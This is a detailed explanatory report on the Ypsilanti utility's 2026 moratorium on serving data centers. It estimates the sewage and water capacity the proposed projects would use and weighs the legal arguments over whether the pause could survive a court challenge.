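The third figure, 5 mgd, is not specific to either project. The township's resolution attributes it to industry guidance, meaning the American Water Works Association's *Cooling the Cloud*, which took it from a 2023 *Washington Post* article. *Big tech data centers target Michigan's resources* (2026), by the Michigan environmental group Flow Water Advocates, gives a range of 1 to 5 mgd for hyperscale centers with evaporative cooling and compares this with the water use of towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people.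 Thor's 3 mgd is in the middle of that range, and the computing center's 500,000 gallons a day is half the minimum.

### How evaporative cooling works

A utility charges for the water that enters a building, but its sewers receive only what goes down the drain. In a typical evaporative system, a coolant absorbs heat from the servers and passes it through a heat exchanger to a separate loop of water. Pumps send this water to a cooling tower, where it trickles down while fans blow air past it. Some of it evaporates, and the rest returns, cooler, to the heat exchanger. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator drains some of the water, called blowdown, whenever the minerals reach a set limit. The operator also adds fresh water to replace what evaporates and drains away.

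Fans also blow a few droplets out of the tower. If we ignore this small loss, called drift, the water going in must equal the water going out:

water added = evaporation + blowdown

Engineers measure how far the minerals have built up in "cycles of concentration". This is the concentration of minerals in the tower's water divided by the concentration in the fresh supply. Almost all the minerals that enter with the supply have to leave in the blowdown, so the more concentrated the blowdown is, the smaller its volume:

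share sent to the sewer = blowdown ÷ water added = 1 ÷ cycles of concentration

Bridge Michigan reported that the utility assumed 50% of the water would return to the sewer, while experts put the share at 20% to 30%. These estimates imply different ways of running the cooling towers. A 50% return means two cycles of concentration, a 30% return means a little over three, and a 20% return means five.

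The operator has a good deal of control over this number. Suppose the computing center buys 500,000 gallons a day and runs at two cycles, so that 250,000 gallons evaporate and 250,000 go to the sewer. At five cycles it still evaporates 250,000 gallons, because the servers give off the same heat. But it buys only 312,500 gallons and sends 62,500 to the sewer, which cuts the sewer flow by three quarters. An operator who pays by the gallon for both water and sewage has a strong reason to run at more cycles, so 50% is probably too high for a well-run system.

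The water's mineral content limits how many cycles an operator can run. The American Water Works Association lists chloride below 50 milligrams per liter as a typical requirement for the incoming supply. Water that starts at 50 reaches 250 at five cycles, which can corrode equipment unless the operator has paid for better materials. A treatment plant receives less blowdown at five cycles than at two, but the blowdown is two and a half times as concentrated and may be harder to treat.

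Closed-loop cooling avoids the regular blowdown because no water evaporates. Fans cool the sealed pipes with outside air, as in a car's radiator. Most of the building's sewage then comes from its toilets and sinks. But a developer may call a system closed-loop when only the indoor circuit is sealed and an evaporative tower outside still removes the heat, so a board would need to ask how the heat leaves the site.

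### The calculation

For the high case, take Thor at 3 mgd and the computing center at 0.5 mgd, and assume that half of the water returns:

- Water bought: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 mgd
- Sewage produced: 3.5 × 50% = 1.75 mgd
- Share of spare sewage treatment: 1.75 ÷ 5 = 35%, or 1.75 ÷ 4 = 44%

Winters made the same calculation for Bridge Michigan using 5 mgd of spare capacity and got close to one-third. The table repeats the calculation for the other published figures, showing each as a percentage of the 4 to 5 mgd of spare treatment capacity, rounded to the nearest whole number.

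| Water bought | 50% returned | 30% returned | 20% returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects, Thor at 3 mgd (3.5 mgd) | 1.75 mgd (35–44%) | 1.05 mgd (21–26%) | 0.70 mgd (14–18%) |
| Both projects, Thor at 1 mgd (1.5 mgd) | 0.75 mgd (15–19%) | 0.45 mgd (9–11%) | 0.30 mgd (6–8%) |
| Computing center alone (0.5 mgd) | 0.25 mgd (5–6%) | 0.15 mgd (3–4%) | 0.10 mgd (2–3%) |

Using the lower estimate for Thor reduces the result about as much as using the experts' lowest estimate of the share of water returned to the sewer. If both are right, the two projects would take less than a tenth of the spare treatment capacity.

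YCUA would have to supply the full 3.5 mgd whether or not any of it came back as sewage, and that is 35% to 44% of the 8 to 10 mgd of spare water supply. If 20% to 30% of the water returned, the projects would take only 14% to 26% of the spare sewage treatment capacity, a smaller share than they would take of the spare water supply.

### Could two data centers use up the capacity?

On the published averages, the two proposed data centers would not take up YCUA's capacity, contrary to Stumbo's warning at the April meeting that two large data centers could. Even if all the water they used returned to the sewer, as YCUA's resolution wrongly assumes, they would produce 3.5 million gallons of sewage a day, which would use 70% to 88% of the spare treatment capacity.

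Her claim is true of larger projects. Two data centers each using 5 mgd, the maximum in the township's resolution, would need 10 mgd, at least as much as the entire spare water supply. If half of that water returned as sewage, they would also use up the spare sewage treatment capacity. Stumbo did not name the two centers, so she may have meant hypothetical ones. But only two were publicly seeking YCUA's water at the time, and many listeners will have assumed she meant them.

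Winters told Bridge Michigan that if the two facilities connected, there would be no other building in the township "until that wastewater treatment plant was expanded". This contradicts his own estimate, which leaves about two-thirds of the spare capacity for other customers.

The township can make a weaker argument that is consistent with these figures, which is that a community might reasonably prefer to keep sewage treatment capacity for housing. According to Flow Water Advocates, a town uses about 100 gallons of water per person per day. At that rate, the two data centers would in the high case take up treatment capacity that could otherwise serve about 17,500 people, in a township of about 55,000. The computing center alone would take up enough for about 2,500. Keeping that capacity for housing is a choice about priorities and does not show that the system lacks capacity. The distinction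 matters to the university, which argues that YCUA may limit service only for documented shortages or to protect water quality.

### Does hardly any water return?

Joe Sovas, vice president of Matrix Consulting Engineers in Lansing, told Bridge Michigan the opposite, that even large evaporative systems send back an amount "just like the shower and bathroom water that any office would have".

This is a fair description of closed-loop cooling, but it is hard to reconcile with how a cooling tower works. Suppose the computing center had 200 people on site who each used 15 gallons a day. Their sewage would come to 3,000 gallons, or 0.6% of the 500,000 gallons the center planned to buy. To discharge that little, the cooling system would have to run at about 167 cycles of concentration. Ordinary tap water would coat the equipment with minerals long before it reached that level.

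An operator could get close to zero by treating the blowdown on site and removing the salt as a solid, but this is expensive and uses energy. Without such equipment, the other experts' range of 20% to 30% is much more believable. Sovas's claim is proportionally further from the likely figure than the 50% assumption is, and believing it would be the more dangerous mistake for a utility. The utility could approve a connection and then receive 100,000 gallons of salty water a day that it had not planned for.

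### Why averages mislead

All of these calculations use average daily flows. Pipes, pumps and treatment tanks have to cope with the worst hours of the year.

A utility that supplies a data center has to plan for the hottest days, when water use can be far above average. Microsoft says that most of its data center campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, will have closed-loop cooling, but the site will still need extra water in hot weather, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. City projections for the first phase show a peak of 234,000 gallons a day but a total of only 2.8 million gallons a year, according to Vernon Reporter's *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*. That total averages about 7,700 gallons a day, so the peak is about 30 times the average.

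The Wisconsin figures for sewage vary in the same way. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the first phase would discharge about 81,000 gallons a day and 2 million gallons a year. The daily figure must be a peak, because 81,000 gallons every day would come to almost 30 million a year. About 35% of the water would return to the sewer on a peak day, compared with about 71% over the whole year, presumably because toilets and other ordinary uses make up more of the total in cool weather. Because the share changes with the season, any single percentage is approximate.

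The university's figure of 500,000 gallons a day for the computing center may also understate peak use. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat from 100 megawatts of computing this way would take about 950,000 gallons a day. At five cycles of concentration, the center would need to buy about 1.2 million gallons a day, more than twice the university's figure. Either the design would have used outside air to remove much of the heat, even in summer, or the 500,000 gallons was an average that included cooler days. Ceccio's phrase "highest operating level" could refer only to the computers' workload, not to the weather.

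Rain affects the sewage plant more than heat does. The plant is rated for an average of 51.2 mgd over a year. But rainwater gets into the sewers, and YCUA estimates that a storm of the size expected once in 25 years could raise the flow into the plant to 102 mgd. The plant can then treat about 63 mgd and divert the rest into tanks and basins that hold 14.84 million gallons. If they fill up, partially treated sewage mixes with the treated water leaving the plant.

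At a steady 102 mgd, the storage would fill in about nine hours. An additional 1.75 mgd from the two data centers would shorten that by about 24 minutes. YCUA expects its storage to be large enough for such a storm, and the data centers would make little difference. They could avoid adding to the problem if their service agreements required them to hold blowdown in their own tanks during heavy rain.

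The pipes near each site are a more likely obstacle than the plant's capacity. Blackburn told Planet Detroit that serving several hyperscale data centers could affect the capacity of the collection system as well as the plant. The system has more than 200 miles of local collection sewers and 33 pump stations, according to YCUA's *Service Area* page. Even if the plant has plenty of room, the sewer leading to it may be too small. The American Water Works Association warns that developers often choose cheap land far from a utility's largest mains. They can also finish a building faster than the utility can plan, permit and build the pipes for it.

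The flow into the sewer also depends on how quickly the computing center releases its blowdown. Releasing 250,000 gallons evenly over a day would add about 174 gallons a minute, and draining it in six hours would add four times that. The result in the table would be the same either way because it is based on the daily total.

In March 2026, YCUA was already seeking federal money to rehabilitate a booster pump station on Textile Road, the same road as the university's preferred site. Nothing in the minutes connects that work with the computing center. It would be worth finding out whether the station would serve the project and, if so, how much it could pump before and after the repairs.

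The association recommends asking every applicant for its average flow, maximum daily and instantaneous demand, monthly use and expansion schedule. YCUA could use those figures to replace the public estimates with calculations of how much capacity each site would take on the hottest day and in the wettest week.

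## Whether a utility may lawfully refuse data centers

A public utility can usually pause new connections while it works out how much it can supply, but its legal position is weak if it refuses service to stop a project it dislikes. YCUA's ban has features of both. No published Michigan decision seems to settle whether a utility owned by local governments may suspend service to a single industry, so a judge would have to rely on general rules and cases from other states.

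A 12-month pause would probably survive a court challenge if YCUA carries out the studies it promised. The university's case will get stronger if the ban continues without results. Neither side appears to have sued as of December 5, 2026.

### The university's letter

The university sent YCUA a letter on April 21, 2026, the day before the vote. The letter, signed by Grand Rapids attorney Charles Denton, asked YCUA to reject any moratorium aimed at one sector and to decide each request through its usual permits and technical reviews. If YCUA did not, the university reserved the right to pursue "all rights and claims for necessary relief", according to the copy 404 Media obtained. Luther Blackburn, YCUA's director, declined to comment on possible litigation but said he believed the utility had acted lawfully and followed industry best practice.

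Denton mainly argues that a utility may suspend service only for reasons connected with running it. In one passage he lists documented capacity constraints, public health issues and "genuine financing challenges" as valid reasons. In another, which Bridge Michigan quotes, he claims that state law allows limits only for "water quality protection or documented capacity constraints". The second list leaves out financing, so YCUA's lawyers could argue that the valid reasons are less fixed than he suggests.

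YCUA's best reply is that measuring its capacity is also part of running a utility. If it had to document a shortage before it could pause, it would have to keep promising capacity during the months it spent measuring how much it had. Blackburn has made part of this argument, telling Bridge Michigan that the ban protects the system's capacity and long-term sustainability. Sarah Mills, who directs a center at the University of Michigan that works with communities, called it "rational" for local officials to evaluate whether they can serve new customers. She was not giving a legal opinion, but courts apply a similar test to many government decisions.

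Denton also argued, correctly, that nothing in the record showed a capacity problem at YCUA. The resolution cites "documented evidence of extreme water and sewer demand and infrastructure strain", but that evidence comes from an American Water Works Association paper on data centers in general and doesn't concern YCUA's own pipes or treatment plant.

The same paper, included in the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's (YCUA) packet, gives an example of a documented constraint. The Warrior River Water Authority in Bessemer, Alabama, can supply about 6 million gallons a day, and it received a request for 2 million gallons a day for a proposed data center. It replied that it would struggle to provide this without significant upgrades. The Alabama request was for a third of the utility's total supply, while the computing center's request was for about a twentieth of YCUA's spare capacity.

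### What YCUA's managers said in 2025

The university's most useful evidence came from YCUA. In 2025 Blackburn confirmed that the computing center's proposed 200,000 gallons a day was well within the utility's capacity. Sean Knapp, YCUA's director of service operations, told Planet Detroit that year that the utility was operating below capacity and that adding the data center "would help mitigate overall costs by improving efficiency and cost distribution." Denton cited both managers' views in his letter.

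Knapp's point is that a utility has to maintain its mains, pumps and treatment tanks however much water it sells, so an extra customer spreads those fixed costs over more gallons. This helps other customers only if the new customer needs no expensive construction or pays for it. YCUA's resolution orders a study of that question. But Knapp's statement makes it hard for YCUA to claim that serving the computing center would cause a financing problem, at least until the study is done.

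YCUA can say that its managers were talking about a smaller project. By February 2026, two months before Denton relied on the 200,000-gallon figure, the university was publicly using 500,000. The estimate has since risen to as much as 650,000 gallons a day at full size, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026). Because the estimate more than tripled in 16 months, the developer has little ground to object to another review. However, the larger figure would still be less than a tenth of the spare water supply Blackburn described, so the increase is a stronger reason for a review than for a refusal.

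Each of the 2025 statements also concerned a single project, but a utility has to plan for both, and the larger Thor project was already seeking YCUA's water by August 2025. The managers mainly discussed volume, whereas YCUA now has questions about the salt, chemicals and heat in a data center's wastewater.

Neither manager promised service. Casual remarks by staff do not usually bind a public board, which acts by voting. A court could still treat the managers' remarks as evidence, since a manager's statements about his own work are generally admissible against his employer. YCUA needs to explain what changed between July 2025 and April 2026. Blackburn's remark on the eve of the vote that the situation was "evolving and fluid" does not explain the change. A one-page memo comparing the old and new estimates, and adding Thor's, would be far more useful in court than the resolution's general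 claims about the industry.

### The charges of discrimination and pretext

Denton objected that the ban depends on what a building is called and disregards the building's effect on the system. Other customers could keep connecting and using up available capacity while data centers waited. The day after it voted for the ban, YCUA could have approved a housing development that needed as much treatment capacity as the computing center.

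The best argument for treating data centers differently is that their sewage and pattern of demand can differ from those of other customers. YCUA has decades of experience with household sewage and can predict it fairly well. Blowdown from cooling towers is saltier and sometimes warmer, and a data center's water use can rise sharply in hot weather. These differences could justify a separate review, but they don't apply to every building under the ban, because a data center with closed-loop cooling might send YCUA little besides ordinary sewage.

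Denton called YCUA's studies "undefined", which was only partly fair. The draft resolution in the board's packet already listed six analyses before he sent the letter. But it gave no budget, method or completion date for any of them, and YCUA had not yet asked consultants for bids.

His final charge was that the ban is pretextual, meaning YCUA's stated reason hides the real one. Paul Corliss, a university spokesman, later called the ban the "latest effort to block the use of existing surplus water capacity." The township's attorney, Doug Winters, had already told the trustees that their request was not focused on any one data center. YCUA's strongest evidence that it isn't singling out the computing center is the Thor project, which a utility worried about capacity would want to include because it could use several times as much water.

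### What YCUA's founding law allows

Act 233 of 1955, YCUA's founding law, lets it run water and sewer systems but does not mention moratoriums. YCUA would argue that the power to run a system includes deciding when it can safely take on new customers. The university would answer that a utility has only the powers the legislature gave it, and that those powers do not include control over land use.

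Both arguments are reasonable, so the outcome would depend on YCUA's purpose. The utility's power to run the sewers allows a pause to protect them, but not one to keep a weapons laboratory out of the township.

The university would have to take the dispute to court, because the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, does not regulate utilities owned by local governments.

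### The duty to serve

Courts have long held that a business with a monopoly on something people need must supply everyone in its territory who meets its reasonable conditions. Michigan's Supreme Court recognized this duty in *Williams v. Mutual Gas Co.* (1884), a customer's dispute with a Detroit gas company. The reasoning applies equally to water, because a landowner cannot choose between rival water mains. Many American courts hold publicly owned utilities to a similar standard.

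A utility's duty to serve has limits. It may treat customers differently if they differ in ways that affect the cost or difficulty of serving them, and it does not have to take a new customer if that would leave existing ones short. It may also require the customer to pay for a new main. But it can't refuse an applicant because it dislikes the applicant's business.

A utility's duty to serve is usually strongest inside the territory of the governments that own it. The computing center would be in Ypsilanti Township, one of YCUA's two founders, which helps the university's case. Thor's site is in Augusta Township, which buys its service from YCUA under a contract. Outside the owners' territory, courts often look to the contract to decide what the utility owes. Augusta Township might therefore have a better claim than Thor if its contract entitles it to a set amount of water or sewer capacity.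 Officials at both Augusta Township and YCUA should check the wording, because the ban did not cancel existing contracts.

Michigan courts give public utilities considerable freedom on technical questions. In *City of Novi v. City of Detroit* (1989), the suburb of Novi challenged Detroit's method of setting water rates. The state Supreme Court required Novi to prove that the method was unreasonable and warned judges against replacing a utility's technical judgment with their own. In *Mapleview Estates v. City of Brown City* (2003), the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld higher water and sewer connection fees that a housing developer had challenged.

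These decisions help YCUA less than they seem to, because Detroit had a formula for the judges to defer to, while YCUA had not calculated anything when it imposed the ban. Its position would be much stronger if it finished the capacity studies and then refused a connection because of the results. The Brown City case also points to an alternative, since a utility worried about the cost of serving a large customer can often charge that customer for it.

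### State and federal limits on new connections

Denton's claim that state law allows only certain limits on service seems too broad. Michigan's environment department must approve new public sewers and water mains, and it can withhold a permit when the existing system lacks capacity. Under the federal Clean Water Act, if a treatment plant violates its discharge permit, the state can ask a court to stop new users from connecting. These rules let regulators restrict connections when there is a documented problem, but that doesn't mean a local utility may never pause new connections for any other reason.

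YCUA also has its own power to refuse harmful sewage. Federal rules require a plant of its size to be able to deny or restrict an industrial discharge that would make the plant violate its permit. They prohibit discharges that would heat the flow entering the plant above 104 degrees Fahrenheit, unless the regulator approves a different limit.

YCUA's clearest authority for turning away a data center is its power to refuse or limit wastewater discharges. That power also weakens the case for a ban, because YCUA could already use it to deal with salty or hot wastewater. It could have asked the university for the volume, temperature and chemistry of its planned discharge, then refused or limited the discharge if the figures were unacceptable. YCUA's best argument for a general pause is that it couldn't judge the combined effect of several data centers one application at a time.

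### Rational-basis review

The university or Thor could also argue that the ban violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which limits how far a government may treat similar people differently. For most economic rules, courts ask only whether the difference in treatment is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The government usually wins under this test, called rational-basis review.

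Michigan applies the same test. In *Crego v. Coleman* (2000), a child support case, the state Supreme Court required a challenger to show that a law was arbitrary and wholly unrelated to its purpose. The US Supreme Court went further in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, holding that courts can uphold a law based on any reason the government might plausibly have had, even without evidence that it was the real one. YCUA could easily meet that standard, because data centers can use a great deal of water and YCUA did not know how much it could supply to them.

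Three other decisions show how a challenger might still win.

In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities. It cited concerns such as the home's size and the risk of flooding, but it let hospitals and apartment buildings open in the same area without such a permit. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to the home because the city's reasons applied equally to the buildings it allowed. The university could compare this with YCUA's willingness to connect a factory that used as much water as the computing center. YCUA would answer that a data center's sewage and peak demand are different.

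*Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) began when Grace Olech, an Illinois homeowner, asked her village to connect her house to its water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of land for access, though it asked other owners for only 15 feet. She claimed that officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case continue, holding that even one person can bring an equal protection claim if a government treats her differently from similar people without a rational reason. The university's case would be harder because the ban also denies service to Thor.

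The federal appeals court that covers Michigan has also ruled against a water utility under this lenient test. In *Golden v. City of Columbus* (2005), it rejected an Ohio city's policy of denying water to tenants because of other people's debts. Collecting debts was a legitimate aim, but withholding water from someone who owed nothing was not a rational way to collect them. YCUA's ban is more closely connected to its stated aim.

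The university may not be able to use this argument. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a state is not a "person" under the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee also protects persons, so YCUA could argue that a state university, as part of the state, cannot invoke it. Thor, a private company, would not have this problem.

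Under rational-basis review, a judge could uphold the ban even if the township's real motive was to stop the laboratory. A judge applying the duty to serve would look more closely at whether YCUA's reason for refusing had to do with running the utility. The university would therefore do better to bring its case in a Michigan court, based on the duty to serve.

### Robinson v. City of Boulder

The case closest to the university's argument comes from Colorado. In the 1960s the city of Boulder marked out an area beyond its borders where it intended to be the only supplier of water and sewer service, partly to influence development there. Landowners later wanted to build homes on about 79 acres in that area. The county required them to obtain water and sewer service first, and Boulder refused to provide it because the project did not fit its plans for limiting growth.

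The Colorado Supreme Court ruled in *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976) for landowners whom the city had refused service. Because Boulder had made itself the only supplier, the court treated it as a public utility, which could refuse service only for reasons related to the utility, such as a shortage of water. Boulder had enough water and its mains were nearby, and the court held that the city's wish to control growth was not a sufficient reason to refuse.

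Neither Boulder nor Ypsilanti Township could stop construction through its own zoning, so each turned to the water supply. If a Michigan judge followed *Robinson* and concluded that YCUA's real aim was to stop the computing center, the ban would probably fail.

But Boulder admitted that it was refusing service to control growth, while YCUA gives reasons related to its system. Boulder's refusal also had no end date and did not depend on any study. YCUA could argue that it has only postponed its answer.

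In 1986, in a dispute between Arapahoe County and Denver's water board, the Colorado Supreme Court narrowed *Robinson* and gave cities more freedom to decide how they supply water outside their borders. That change affects Thor's claim more than the university's, because the university's computing center would be inside the territory of one of YCUA's founders.

A California appeals court disagreed with *Robinson* in *Dateline Builders v. City of Santa Rosa* (1983). It let Santa Rosa refuse a sewer connection to a housing project outside the city because the project conflicted with the city's plan for growth. The decision would be a good precedent for a city that runs its own sewers, but it is less useful to YCUA, which is not responsible for planning land use.

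### Lockary v. Kayfetz

A pause that sounds temporary can last, as it did in Bolinas, a small coastal town north of San Francisco. Its utility district stopped approving new water connections in 1971, citing a shortage. Owners of empty lots, who could not build without water, sued, claiming that the shortage was an excuse to keep new residents out.

A trial judge ruled for the utility without a full trial. In *Lockary v. Kayfetz* (1990), the federal appeals court for the western states reversed much of that decision. It accepted that saving water was a legitimate purpose but found that the owners had produced enough evidence to dispute whether there was a shortage. The court warned that rational-basis review does not protect officials whose conduct is "malicious, irrational or plainly arbitrary". It did not decide that the moratorium was unlawful, and the district kept it for decades afterwards.

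The decision does not bind Michigan courts, and a 12-month ban is very different from one that had already lasted 19 years. Its main lesson is the importance of evidence. The Bolinas owners had to dispute their utility's claims about its supply, whereas the university can quote YCUA's own managers. That might be enough to get the university past an early attempt to dismiss the case. YCUA would then have to pay for a trial, the kind of expense Commissioner Jon Ichesco told WEMU he wanted to limit.

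### What favors the ban

YCUA has a gap in its knowledge because its last wastewater master plan dates from 2018, before either data center was proposed, and the published estimates for both projects have risen steeply since. The resolution orders studies of the relevant subjects and opens them to outside review, which the board would have had little reason to promise if it only wanted to block a building.

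The ban is also temporary, at least as written. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded compensation after a planning agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The US Supreme Court held that such a pause is not automatically a taking of property that the government must pay for, because planners need time to make good decisions. But it said a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

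YCUA's 12-month ban falls just within that limit. But the resolution lets the ban continue until the studies are complete, so it could exceed the limit without another vote. A fixed end date of April 22, 2027 would remove that risk.

The university would also have trouble showing that the ban has harmed it so far. It plans to start construction no earlier than late 2027, and courts are often reluctant to decide a dispute that may resolve itself. The university could reply that it has to design the cooling system and hire builders well before then, and can't sensibly do either without knowing whether it will have water.

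### What hurts it

The township has repeatedly opposed the computing center in public. Two weeks before it asked for the ban, its board voted against a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township, for reasons unrelated to sewers. On its web page about the project, Ypsilanti Township reports the utility's ban and tells residents that officials are "using every available tool to push back". In August the township also suspended approvals for large electrical structures, which makes the request to YCUA look like part of a campaign.

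YCUA is legally separate from the township, so the township's motives are not automatically YCUA's. But the township appoints a majority of the board, including its own officials Brenda Stumbo and Gloria Peterson. This overlap probably does not invalidate the vote, though it helps the university argue that the stated reasons for the ban are a pretext.

YCUA could have avoided much of this problem if Stumbo and Peterson had abstained, since the other three commissioners could still have passed the ban. Those three had approved a legal settlement in another matter four weeks earlier, with Stumbo absent and Peterson abstaining. YCUA already guards against divided loyalties in individual disputes. Ichesco, who represents the city, hears cases from the township, and David Ostrowski, who represents the township, hears cases from the city. A similar arrangement would be sensible for votes on the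 computing center.

The resolution contains more evidence for the university. Its title describes the ban as "in response to" Michigan's tax incentives for data centers, and the text includes complaints about their effect on local governments and schools. YCUA collects no taxes and runs no schools, so a judge would find a reason unrelated to water or sewage on the first page. The board could fix this by passing a revised resolution that drops the complaints about taxes and adds YCUA's capacity figures.

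The ban's treatment of other large customers is harder to fix. YCUA has no good reason to exempt a food factory that uses as much water as a data center if its concern is volume, or to include a data center that produces almost no salty wastewater if its concern is discharge. A limit based on volume and discharge would answer both objections but might let the computing center connect.

### The laboratory's role

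The university could also cite the federal government's interest in the project, though the published excerpts of Denton's letter do not mention it. State and local governments may not discriminate against the federal government or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law applied only to people working for the federal government there.

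Los Alamos is due to take roughly 90 percent of the computing center's capacity, according to *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the project. The comparison with Hanford is weak because YCUA's ban, unlike the township's resolution against the laboratory, does not name Los Alamos and applies equally to Thor's commercial project.

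The laboratory's commitment is also uncertain. It has not promised any money, and a spokesperson told Giella that the classified computing center was not in the federal nuclear agency's budget plans for later years. A court would probably want a signed agreement before treating the ban as an obstacle to federal work.

### The lawsuits threatened so far

The university has not publicly followed up its April threat with a lawsuit. It has reasons to wait, since the ban could end before construction begins and the university has been considering other ways to cool the building, including reclaimed wastewater. It may also need the utility's cooperation for decades.

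The pressure to act increased on November 19, when the regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs. A university about to sign building contracts can more easily show that a delay would cost it money.

The township made its own threat that month, a lawsuit over the facility, according to a November 17 headline on its web page. Two days later, after the regents' vote, *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026) reported that the township would sue. Officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project, according to *'We don't want your community benefits'* (Allnutt, 2026). The university was still going ahead on December 5, according to *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research* (Harb, 2026). No suit from the township had come to light by then.

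At a panel discussion on November 19, Winters said the university had "gone far afield" in its use of its constitutional independence, which suggests the township's case would challenge the university's right to build without local approval. A state-law case of that kind would probably go to the Michigan Court of Claims, which hears cases against state bodies. Even if the township won, the ruling would not settle whether YCUA's ban was lawful.

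A federal lawsuit elsewhere in Michigan may provide some guidance sooner. In August 2026, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued the city of Gibraltar, south of Detroit, claiming that its moratorium unlawfully stopped their data center application, according to Petrus (2026), in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*. The moratorium lasts one year, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*. A ruling could show how a federal judge in Michigan views a one-year pause aimed at data centers. It would be less helpful on the duty to serve, because Gibraltar suspended a development application rather than water and sewer service.

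If the township sues the university, it will have to be careful what it says in its complaint. The more the township emphasizes nuclear weapons and its own determination to stop the project, the more evidence it gives the university that the utility's ban was a pretext.

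## The studies the utility has a year to finish

YCUA has to complete six studies before the ban can end, and the resolution describes each in a few lines at most. The list, in the April packet from the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, covers:

- long-term water supply, including peak demand, drought and emergencies
- sewer and treatment capacity, including the chemistry and temperature of the discharge
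- effects on other customers' rates
- the pipes, pumps and plant that data centers would require, and their cost
- the environment and sustainability
- emergency response

The resolution does not specify which results would lead YCUA to serve a data center, refuse it or attach conditions. The board should set that standard before the results arrive. If it waits, an applicant will suspect that the commissioners chose the standard to fit the decision they wanted.

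### Why YCUA lacked the answers

A wastewater master plan forecasts how much sewage a utility will receive and identifies the pipes and equipment it will need. YCUA's plan dates from 2018, before both data center proposals, and the utility's director, Luther Blackburn, said it needed an updated study, Michigan Public reported. YCUA also has a water master plan, which the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (2024) summarized in an appendix to a project plan for its drinking water system. The more obvious gap is therefore in sewage planning.

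YCUA already has flow data from a metering program it has run since 2013 to bill the communities that send it sewage. Engineers use data from 10 meters to analyze flows across the whole system, and the board renewed the program's contracts in March 2026. A consultant could use those records to establish present flows, but forecasting what each community will send in 10 or 20 years is harder.

Blackburn told Bridge Michigan that many questions remained about the temperature of data centers' wastewater and the contaminants in it. The centers' peak water demand is also hard to predict, because it usually follows their electricity use and may come at different times from other customers' peaks.

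### What the water associations advise

*Cooling the Cloud*, a paper by the American Water Works Association, lists eight things for utilities to consider, including the source of their water and what could go wrong. The list does not include a moratorium. The association recommends that large new customers submit detailed figures before they get approval to start building, and that the utility then negotiate changes, such as a different cooling system. It thinks utilities are well equipped to do this because they have long experience with industrial customers.

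The association's paper supports YCUA's decision to investigate before promising service, but the resolution overstates the paper's advice by presenting the six studies as the association's recommendations. The association discusses all six subjects but does not prescribe six formal studies. It also advises utilities to consult their neighbors and regional water planners, which the resolution does not require.

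The resolution also relies on the Water Environment Federation, an association of wastewater professionals, but does not name any of its publications. John Ikeda, the federation's chief mission officer, told Bridge Michigan that the main question for a utility is whether it can serve a large industrial customer "while continuing to meet the needs of existing users". The water and sewage studies should answer that question.

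The water works association also warns against overbuilding. If a utility enlarged its plant for data centers that later switched to cooling systems needing far less water, its other customers would have to pay for the unused equipment. The university has already changed its cooling design once, so a main built for the original plan might now be the wrong size.

Forecasts can also be too low. In 2020, officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, expected about 17 million square feet of new data centers between 2021 and 2030. Developers added about 20 million in the first four years, and the county raised its forecast to 43 million. The studies should therefore give a range of forecasts and identify what YCUA can build in stages.

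### Can YCUA deliver the water?

The water study has to establish whether YCUA can buy and pump enough water on the hottest day of a dry year with a major pump or main out of service. YCUA needs the applicant to provide the demand figures and expansion schedule that the association recommends requesting, along with the cooling method and opening date. It also needs a written commitment from its supplier, the Great Lakes Water Authority. A spokesperson for the authority told Bridge Michigan that it was not considering a similar moratorium. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not guarantee any particular volume.

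YCUA should serve the project if it can meet this peak and still keep enough pressure for homes and fire hydrants. If the difficulty lasts only a few hours a day, YCUA should attach a condition to service, such as on-site storage. For example, a data center that uses 500,000 gallons on a hot day, half of it in six hours, would draw about 690 gallons a minute during those hours, twice the day's average. With a 125,000-gallon tank on its own land, it could take a steady 347 gallons a minute and refill the tank when its demand was lower. Refusing service would be reasonable if the supplier could not provide the water, or if the mains could not carry it and could not be enlarged in time.

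### Can the plant treat what comes back?

The sewage study has to determine how much spare capacity the plant and the sewers leading to it have, and whether the plant can handle what the data centers discharge. YCUA has some evidence of trouble in the sewers. In early 2026, it was running a small pilot program to install valves that stop sewage from backing up into basements when the sewers are overloaded. The consultant should check whether the pipes serving either data center get overloaded.

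YCUA needs the discharge's daily volume, release schedule and highest temperature, and a list of every chemical the operator adds. Laboratory results from a similar data center would be better than an estimate. Conventional treatment uses bacteria to break down organic waste but removes very little dissolved salt. Some of the chemicals that keep cooling towers clean could harm those bacteria if the operator released too much at once.

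With these figures, the utility could estimate how the discharge would change the sewage reaching its plant. As a rough example, suppose the computing center discharged 62,500 gallons a day containing 250 milligrams of chloride per liter. That would raise the chloride level in the roughly 21 million gallons the plant treats each day by less than 1 milligram per liter. If the discharge were 95 degrees Fahrenheit and the other sewage 60, the combined flow would be about a tenth of a degree warmer. If the Thor project discharged another 600,000 gallons a day of the same water, the total increases would be less than 8 milligrams per liter and about one degree.

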